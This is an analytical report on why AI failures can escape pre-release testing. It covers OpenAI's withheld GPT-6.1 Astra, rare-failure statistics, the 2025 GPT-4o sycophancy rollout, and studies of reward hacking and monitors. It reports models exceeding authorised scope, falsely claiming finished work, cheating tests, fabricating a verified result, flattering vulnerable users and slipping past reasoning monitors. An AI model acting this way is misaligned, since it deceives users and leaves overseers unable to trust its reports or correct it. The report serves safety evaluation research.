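In September 2026, internal testing led OpenAI to withhold its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, for complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the release because the model didn't meet its standards for safety and alignment. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The details come largely from one report in *The Wall Street Journal*, though Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites *The New York Times* for the decision.

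In the tests, Astra tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking back for instructions, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also fell short in communicating with users about its work. Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the press accounts don't identify.

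To the extent that Astra didn't try to conceal its overreach, the episode is good evidence for the optimistic view, because the developer found the problem before any customer did. Astra also gave up less often when a task became hard, and the tests were good enough to separate this improvement from the new faults.

The false reports are harder to interpret because the public accounts don't establish whether Astra was deliberately concealing what it had done. OpenAI described the behaviour as deceptive and said there was more of it than in the earlier model. If it was overselling of the kind Redwood Research describes, with no plan behind it, it also supports the view. If the concealment was deliberate, the tests caught a model that hid things badly, which would be welcome but would tell us little about failures without deception and nothing about a model that hides things well.

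OpenAI's next step will test the worry about patches. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the company plans to train the same underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6. If a later version does better on the same evaluations, OpenAI will need other evidence to tell whether the faults are gone or only less visible.

The decision also depended on a standard that allows some failures. Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, which suggests that tests of the predecessor also found some. Jain described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off. Failures that a developer accepts at a low rate will keep occurring once the model has millions of users, much as predicted in the forum reply. We also can't tell from a single success how many faults the same tests missed.

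### What the argument takes for granted

Even a model that hides nothing will show its failures in ordinary tests only under certain conditions. A low score for stealth doesn't establish any of them, because they depend on the tests and the testers rather than on the model's honesty. The argument assumes that:

- developers run enough tests to come across the failure at least once, which takes more tests the rarer it is;
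- the people or programs that judge the results recognise the failure when it is in front of them, although Redwood Research found that AI reviewers often missed cheating unless told to look for it;
- the test inputs resemble real use closely enough to set off the failures that would occur there.

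## How rare must a failure be to escape testing?

Suppose, generously, that a developer tests a model on a random sample of the inputs it will receive in real use, and that the graders recognise every failure they see. A failure then escapes testing only if it never occurs during the tests, so the chance of missing it depends only on how often the model fails and how many tests the developer runs.

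### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the share of uses in which the model fails. One test goes well with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits reasonably well with a clean record, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

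p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a model passes all of 10,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3 out of 10,000 uses, or 0.03%. A model that failed at just under that rate would still fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses.

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
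| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

These rates are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. A clean record limits how common a hidden failure could be, but gives no reason to think one exists.

If a failure's true rate is one in 10 million uses, a million tests will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%, so a developer who ran that many tests would probably release the model without having seen it. Over 100 million uses, the expected number of failures is ten, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. A low stealth score doesn't change these probabilities, because the model isn't hiding the failure.

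How much this matters depends on how much harm one failure does. If the model loses a user's draft once in 10 million uses, the developer will hear about it after release and can fix it, with little harm done. But if it wipes a hospital's records at the same rate, serious harm has already been done by the time the developer learns of the problem. The optimistic argument in the previous section relied on small slips turning up before large ones, which may not happen when a failure is both rare and immediately serious.

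The rule of three also assumes that each use is independent of the last. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) states this assumption with the usual justification that software and its surroundings effectively reset between tasks. That is reasonable for short, separate questions, but it seems less so for an agent that works in the same folders all day, because one mistake can lead to the next.

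### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Developers can't run 30 million tests of everything. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while the models answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to predict failures at large scale from a small test.

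They started from the fact that a pass or fail throws away information. An input that produces a dangerous answer once in 100 tries and one that does so once in a billion tries will both usually pass a single test, but the first is a near miss. The elicitation probability, introduced in the previous section, captures the difference. If a developer knows how the worst elicitation probabilities rise as the test set grows, the trend can be carried on to a much larger set. The method has four steps:

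1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each input in the test set, either by running the input many times or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular output.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, but it spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of inputs that score higher, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
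4. Extend the line to inputs too rare to appear in the test set.

For the last step, consider the score that only the top 1 in n inputs reach. There S = 1/n, so the line gives −log n = aψ + b, and therefore:

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Undoing the score gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), or equivalently:

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same fraction, and p climbs towards 1.

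Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.001 and the top 1 in 1,000 reach 0.01. Then −log p is 6.91 at the first point and 4.61 at the second, so it shrinks by a third each time inputs become ten times rarer. (The line through the two points has a slope a of about −5.7 and a constant b of about −15.6.) If this pattern continues, −log p falls to 3.07 at 1 in 10,000 and 2.05 at 1 in 100,000, where the elicitation probability should be about 0.13. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 inputs once would most likely see no failures, but 100,000 inputs should include roughly one that fails about one time in eight.

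Theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values in a big sample approximately follow one of three standard patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. But the main evidence for the line is how well it forecasts.

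The researchers first tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers used up to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the settings they tried for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than the ten highest, was too low 72% of the time, and for a developer it is safer to forecast too high than too low.

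Most of the forecasts are useful, but a single one can miss by much more than a factor of ten, which is already a wide margin. The average error for the worst query was about 1.7 on a scale where 1 means a factor of ten. If 72% of the forecasts were within 1, and both figures cover the same forecasts, the others must have missed by at least 3.4 or so on average, which is a factor of more than a thousand.

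A second experiment, in which no one was trying to misuse the model, is closer to the failures that warning schemes leave out. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a company adapts a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions in which the misaligned answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. When no prompt in the test set had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer would need a forecast, the error rose to 0.14, against 0.18 for the bell curve. This advantage is small, and a choice between two written options is fairly weak evidence about what an agent would do.

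All the models in the study date from 2024. The researchers never forecast beyond 1,000 times the size of their test set, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running all of them. Instead of measuring harm directly, they mostly used the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. They assumed that test inputs resemble real use.

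### Newer ways to measure the tail

The stand-in was the easiest of these weaknesses to address. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer, however worded, to a query. To show how much a single run can miss, they first put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without using tricks to get round the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

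Sampling every query 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers altered the model's internal activity in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely and collected answers from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives an answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a hundredth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, while ordinary sampling needs 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one such answer.

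The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which are the kind of non-strategic failure at issue here. The researchers used 20 leading questions for each fault because ordinary questions would have produced too few bad answers to test the method. Their results therefore don't show how often the same models flatter people in everyday use.

Their most worrying result for testers is that rewording a request can greatly change its chance of getting a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways without changing its meaning. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had about a 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, but one of its rewordings had a 28% chance. A tester could have repeated the original wording a million times and still concluded that the model was safe on that request. However, estimates from some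 of the rewordings did predict the worst cases among the rest, so a tester who tries many wordings can learn about untried ones.

Angell and colleagues needed access to the model's internal workings, and they studied only single answers from models that don't reason at length. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies. It estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. The program sends a batch of random prompts, keeps the tenth that produce the worst replies, looks for similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeats. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final batch count as failures, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

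They report estimates from as few as 200 queries, including for the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the only failure they measured in those two was excessively long replies, and a program assembled the prompts from word fragments, so the figures are useful for comparing models, not for estimating failure rates in use. They also point out that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which does try to estimate those rates, loses precision when events are rare enough.

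These methods make rare failures easier to measure, but they all need someone to specify the failure first, and several need a graded measure of how close the model came to it. Length is easy to grade, but it's harder to say how close an agent that deleted the right folder came to deleting the wrong one.

### Testing the dangerous situations more often

A defender of ordinary testing can answer the rule of three more simply by pointing out that tests don't have to be random. Crash tests don't sample ordinary drives, and a developer can likewise run most of its tests in situations where a failure would be likely or harmful.

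The gain can be very large. For example, the failure that happens once in 10 million uses might happen only when someone asks the model to clear out a backup archive, which is 1 use in 100,000. The model would then fail on 1 in 100 such requests. A tester who knew this would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, compared with about 30 million tests chosen at random. As with the folder clean-ups in the previous section, the tester could still work out the rate in general use.

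There is decent evidence that failures bunch together like this. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school maths problems, generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and tested three fairly small models that almost never got the problems wrong. The rare errors fell on very few versions. In a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the errors by one OpenAI model came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, 81% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came when a certain area was 35.

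Kim and colleagues used this pattern to find failures faster. Their program runs a batch of problems, checks which versions the model got wrong, picks more versions like those, and repeats. It then reweights the results to match the original mix, much as Angell and colleagues do. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to produce an equally precise estimate. This saving matters because measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than detecting a failure. A tester needs around 10 million random samples to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value.

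But the program can't learn from failures until some appear in a batch. If a batch contains none, the next one is drawn the same way. The researchers left out the combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to detect within their budget, and those are the cases where testers would most need help. Also, although the pattern was very strong, it was visible only afterwards, and no one would have guessed in advance that 2/7 was a dangerous fraction.

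So oversampling works if the testers know which situations are dangerous. They often know where a failure would do serious harm, because they can easily list the situations where a model has permission to delete files, send money or change a live system. A developer that tests those situations heavily will rule out many failures. Testers are much less likely to know what triggers a failure within such a situation, which might be an odd folder name or a particular phrase. Knowing where the harm would occur still helps a lot, because testers can set aside the millions of harmless uses. But they can still miss a rare failure within the dangerous situations. By the rule of three, if a developer runs 10,000 tests of file deletion without a failure, a failure rate of up to 0.03% of deletions remains possible.

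The testers also have to run some tests in situations they don't suspect. If they test only deletions, a perfect record doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in other situations.

A developer could instead use a program to search for the dangerous inputs. Jones and colleagues note that the search may waste effort by finding a failure so rare that it would never come up in practice, or may look in the wrong place and miss one that would. Eshra and colleagues add that such a search shows where a model fails but not how often. Searching and forecasting make different assumptions, so a developer who does both is less exposed if either goes wrong.

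### Errors that come and go

The maths errors were useful to testers because they were consistent: the same numbers tripped the same model again and again. Longer and harder tasks may be different. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is the same mistake each time and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They split the error into two parts:

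error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when no errors are.

They gave each question or task to a model at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The share of variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which alone could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent but about as accurate.

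The effect of model size was less clear. The larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models' on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, non-strategic failures deserve more of the attention. Critics thought the conclusion went too far. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, by the forum writer RobertM, accepts the result on task length but disputes the claims about model size. It also objects that incoherence is measured as the share of error that comes from variance, so a model with a tiny total error can still count as highly incoherent if nearly all of that error is variance. One of the researchers replied that the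 word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions even the comparison between long and short reasoning on the same question. A long chain of reasoning can perhaps lead plausibly to more of the possible answers than a short one can. The spread in answers would then come from the question, regardless of the model. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about how models think, but it matters less to a tester, who has to deal with the inconsistency whatever its cause.

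The study is also about common errors. By the rule of three, 30 clean runs of a task can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about failures at a rate of 1 in a million. Rare failures on long tasks could plausibly be just as erratic, but this is a guess.

If a model always fails on 1 task in 100, or fails 1 time in 100 on every task, a randomly chosen test has the same 1% chance of showing a failure. The calculations above therefore hold for random testing in both cases.

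Randomness in failures mainly weakens targeted testing. Once testers find where a consistent failure occurs, they can test there again. For example, when Kim and colleagues counted only errors that survived a majority vote among several attempts, which filters out random slips, their method's advantage on one problem grew from about 4-fold with 4 attempts to 16-fold with 16. The more random the errors are, the less targeting helps, and the closer testers come to needing the full number of random tests. Long tasks also take more time and money to run, so testers will probably run fewer of them.

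An erratic failure is also harder to fix. A developer who sees an agent delete the wrong folder will run the task again, but if the agent fails only 1 time in 100, the second run will almost certainly go well. One good run after a repair is almost no evidence that the repair worked, since the agent would probably have passed anyway. To be 95% confident that the failure rate has fallen below 1 in 100, the developer needs about 300 runs without a failure, and each run may take hours.

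## Can a failure be in plain view and still be missed?

The calculations so far assumed that whoever judges a test recognises every failure in it. Real judges don't. People skim long answers, and automated graders check only what somebody told them to check. Call the judge's sensitivity s, meaning the share of failures that the judge flags when they are there to see. If the model fails in a share p of its outputs, each judged output yields a flagged failure with probability p × s. The chance of at least one flag in n outputs is then:

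1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

Suppose the model fails in 1 of every 1,000 outputs and the developer has 5,000 outputs judged. About five of them should contain the failure. If s, the chance of recognizing the failure in an output that contains it, is 90%, the chance of catching at least one is about 99%. It falls to about 10% if s is 2%. If s is zero, the chance is zero however many outputs are judged.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when the judge is weak. For n outputs and a judge with sensitivity s, the rule of three becomes p ≈ 3/(ns). So 10,000 outputs without a flag rule out failure rates above 0.03% if the judge catches every failure, but only rates above 1.5% if it catches 2% of them.

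An average s can hide a type of failure that the grader never catches. If a grader catches every invented quotation but no flattery, and the two are equally common, its average sensitivity is 50%. Adding a second grader that also misses all flattery would not help.

A flagged failure still reaches users if the developer releases the model anyway. In the spring of 2025, a flawed update to ChatGPT reached users partly because a test was missing and partly because OpenAI overrode a warning.

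### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

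The cause lay in a stage of training where the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably increased it because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

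OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, the users who got the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model and didn't explicitly name sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said the model "felt" slightly off.

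No evaluation in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The offline tests therefore had a sensitivity close to zero for this fault.

The A/B test arguably made the flattery look like an improvement. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had introduced training on the same kind of rating. A user who enjoyed being flattered would have counted in favour of release, so a larger trial could have made the update look even better.

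The staff who felt that something was off had noticed a problem that the tests did not detect. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a subjective impression when the metrics looked good. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

A sycophancy test alone would not have guaranteed a different decision. OpenAI mostly used its evaluations of related faults, such as invented facts and deception, to track progress, and they did not directly block a launch, so managers could have overridden a bad sycophancy score too. Even without a test, managers could have waited a week and asked the staff what was bothering them. But "slightly off" is a weak warning, much easier to dismiss than a measured rate of flattery, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little.

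OpenAI's changes dealt with both faults. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B results look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

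The episode gives some support to the view that failures without deception come to light. By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. But the correction came after release, and a stealth test would not have made it come sooner.

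### Work that looks finished

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. Judging a piece of research or a large change to a program is harder, because the reviewer may have to redo much of the work to tell whether it is any good.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research report on models that oversell their work, gives several examples of failures missed in plain view. In one, he asked a model to write questions that each needed several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw. Asking that question took almost no effort and raised the sensitivity of the check from roughly zero to nearly complete.

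Such failures aren't always so easy to catch. Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers, and the first model's write-up sometimes misled them into crediting it with something it hadn't achieved. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer exactly which kind of cheating to look for. Attempts that involved cheating got less done but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Claude Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, though he wasn't sure how far this applied elsewhere. Checks he tailored to particular problems solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

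*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) collects developers' figures on how models behave when given coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Rates in ordinary use should be much lower because most tasks can be completed.

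OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an estimate closer to ordinary use, from a simulation in which a new model rewrites the last reply in real conversations. In ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in coding work by OpenAI's own staff, it more often did things a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate at about 1 in 400 tasks and includes made-up research results among the examples. In one case from internal use, a script had been given the expected answer to an equation, but the model edited a research draft to say that the equation had been computed and verified, which it knew was false.

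The rates fell again with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 (it held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra). On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was broken, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI treats false reports as a safety matter because they make it harder for people to supervise a model.

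All these figures depend on what the judge counts. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the measured rate of covert actions on a coding task that can't be completed fell from 57% to 2.1% when the testers adopted a stricter definition of deception. The stricter definition may well be better for studying scheming. But a developer that counts only clear deception will record few failures even if the model often leaves users with a false impression, so it needs to count false impressions separately.

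Greenblatt was not reassured by Astra's results either, and Transformer quotes him as saying that he did not find it encouraging to see specific misbehaviours drop from a high rate to about zero. The worry about patches applies here too, since the model may now avoid only the misbehaviour that testers know how to recognise. This is somewhat less likely because OpenAI built several of the evaluations after training, but OpenAI also cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

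### What monitors of reasoning can miss

A monitor reading the model's chain of thought could often catch false reports before a user relied on them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes (cases where a model gets a good score in a way the task's author didn't intend) include an explicit rationale in the reasoning. But the rationale often presents the trick as legitimate problem-solving. Some agents reason openly about fooling the grader, which is closer to strategy than to carelessness, so not all reward hacking counts as non-strategic failure.

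A monitor that checks a model's reasoning for a plan to mislead may find nothing if the model has no such plan. OpenAI tested a monitor that could read only the reasoning, on tasks with faulty tools or impossible coding problems. It missed more of GPT-5.6 Sol's false reports than of GPT-5.5's. In the missed cases that OpenAI reviewed, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that its tools weren't working and frequently assumed the fault was temporary, looked for a way round it or planned to be open about it. Its final answer could still present unverified work as done. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had been made.

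Google DeepMind names chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard for models that reach its stealth threshold. A monitor could be good at detecting signs of a plan to deceive and still miss many careless false reports. It should catch many more of them if it also reads the final answer and can tell whether that answer is true.

### Can a subtle failure be serious?

The GPT-4o update suggests that a serious failure can slip past a judge even when it is easy to see. This weakens a defense that supporters of the schemes might offer, that failures a judge misses are mild because real damage gets noticed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. Anyone who read that answer would probably have seen the danger, but OpenAI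 judged the update largely by aggregate scores, which a few such answers would barely change.

Safety research offers a stronger case. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into whether the next model is safe. They assume the agents aren't scheming, but argue that the agents could still produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, which would lead people to release a dangerous model.

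Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding how far the results of an honesty test on today's model apply to a more capable one. Agents trained on these flawed judgements will learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every 1,000 research reports contain 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and that graders catch 90% of the obvious ones and 2% of the subtle ones. At first they flag about 81 mistakes. Training against those flags might remove all the obvious mistakes and leave all 10 subtle ones. The graders would then flag fewer than one mistake per 1,000 reports, and the work would look almost perfect.

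Studies that are each sound can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose that ten studies each have a 1 in 5 chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about 1 in 10 million. If they all depend on one assumption with a 1 in 5 chance of being false, that chance is at least 1 in 5. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be especially prone to such shared errors, since copies of one model share their training and ways of reasoning.

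In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Here, people may discover the mistake only after releasing a model that can do great harm. The researchers support this forecast about future systems mainly by argument, and they accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Still, the forecast shows that a failure can be subtle and serious without any deception.

Security code could fail in a similar way. An agent might write a login system that wrongly accepts expired passwords in one unusual case. Every test that checks whether legitimate users can log in would pass, and the flaw would do no visible harm until an attacker found it. The measurements above concern false reports about work, so they don't show how often models write flaws like this one. But a model could write such a flaw without planning to, and because the flaw is hard to notice, it could spread to many computers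 before anyone fixed it.

OpenAI's severity scale barely accounts for this possibility. It runs from 0 to 4, and misaligned behaviour gets a 4 only if it is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI has never seen outside artificial tests of the monitor. An agent that carelessly destroyed a hospital's records could apparently score no higher than 3. The company describes exaggerated claims of success as mostly low in severity. That seems right for a typical coding task, but the severity depends on what someone later does with the claim.

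A model that only tries to make its work look good is less dangerous than an equally capable model with a hidden goal. The model with a hidden goal would put its errors where they do the most damage and defend them when questioned. The other cuts corners wherever checking is weak, and many of those places don't matter much. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

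This advantage is smaller in safety research than elsewhere, because errors that look like success are all biased in the same direction. A model that tends to make its project look successful is more likely to report that a safety method works than that it doesn't. Greenblatt thinks the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it, partly because he expects developers to hand most safety research over to AI. In April 2026, he gave about a 70% chance that within a year the particular faults he had seen would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. But he thought it very likely that similar faults would persist on work where human experts often disagree.

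A developer also has trouble measuring how sensitive its judges are on that kind of work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them. The share found is a direct estimate of s, but only for the kinds of error that a person or model thought to plant.

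## Which failures appear only once a model is in use?

A developer can run a huge number of tests, have excellent judges review every result, and still miss a failure triggered by something that occurs in real use but not in the tests. This can happen even if the model hides nothing.

Real use differs from testing in at least four ways. People ask questions that testers didn't think of. Their conversations also run longer. The model reads its earlier replies as part of the input, so a small mistake in the second reply can affect the twentieth. Live tools are less predictable than test tools, because searches fail and files change. The developer may also rewrite the model's standing instructions after release, so that every later conversation starts with text that no earlier test contained. OpenAI did this when it was trying to reduce the flattery in one version of GPT-4o.

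An incidental detail can change a model's answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose the influence. In another experiment, coding agents grading a file of answers gave higher marks to those labeled with a more capable model's name, although a single model had written them all. In real use, an agent could find such a label in a company's files, or a chatbot could remember a user's investments from an earlier chat.

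The biases were often small, but Betley and colleagues argue that the tests in developers' model cards miss them. A test won't reveal a bias if it leaves out the detail that triggers it, and a judge who sees only one version of the answer has nothing to compare it with.

### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to test a new model on things people have really said to an old one. The ChatGPT estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in the previous section came from a simulation of this kind. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI does it and check how well it works. The method has five steps:

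1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast for real use.
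5. After release, apply the same procedures to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern honesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They made the final forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

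The simplest forecast is whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among comparable categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

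That's a large gap, but 13 cases is a small sample, and all of them concern forbidden content. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to any of these prompts, so they couldn't predict a change in either direction. When smaller changes are counted too, the replays are right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. A likely reason the replays do better is that prompts chosen because they tripped up old models are a poor guide to how a new model will answer ordinary people.

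The forecast rates also matched the real ones fairly well. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. However, a high correlation is easy to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for forecasts from the replays and 0.87 for forecasts that assume GPT-5.4 will behave like GPT-5.2.

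The researchers' test of this gave a similar result. They had predicted that the replays would be more accurate than assuming no change, but they found no significant improvement (p = 0.66, against a usual threshold of 0.05). The replays had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The replay method is mainly useful when something changes, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. For GPT-5.4, the rate predicted from replays was 198 misstated or invented tool results per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was about 207, up from 65 for GPT-5.2.

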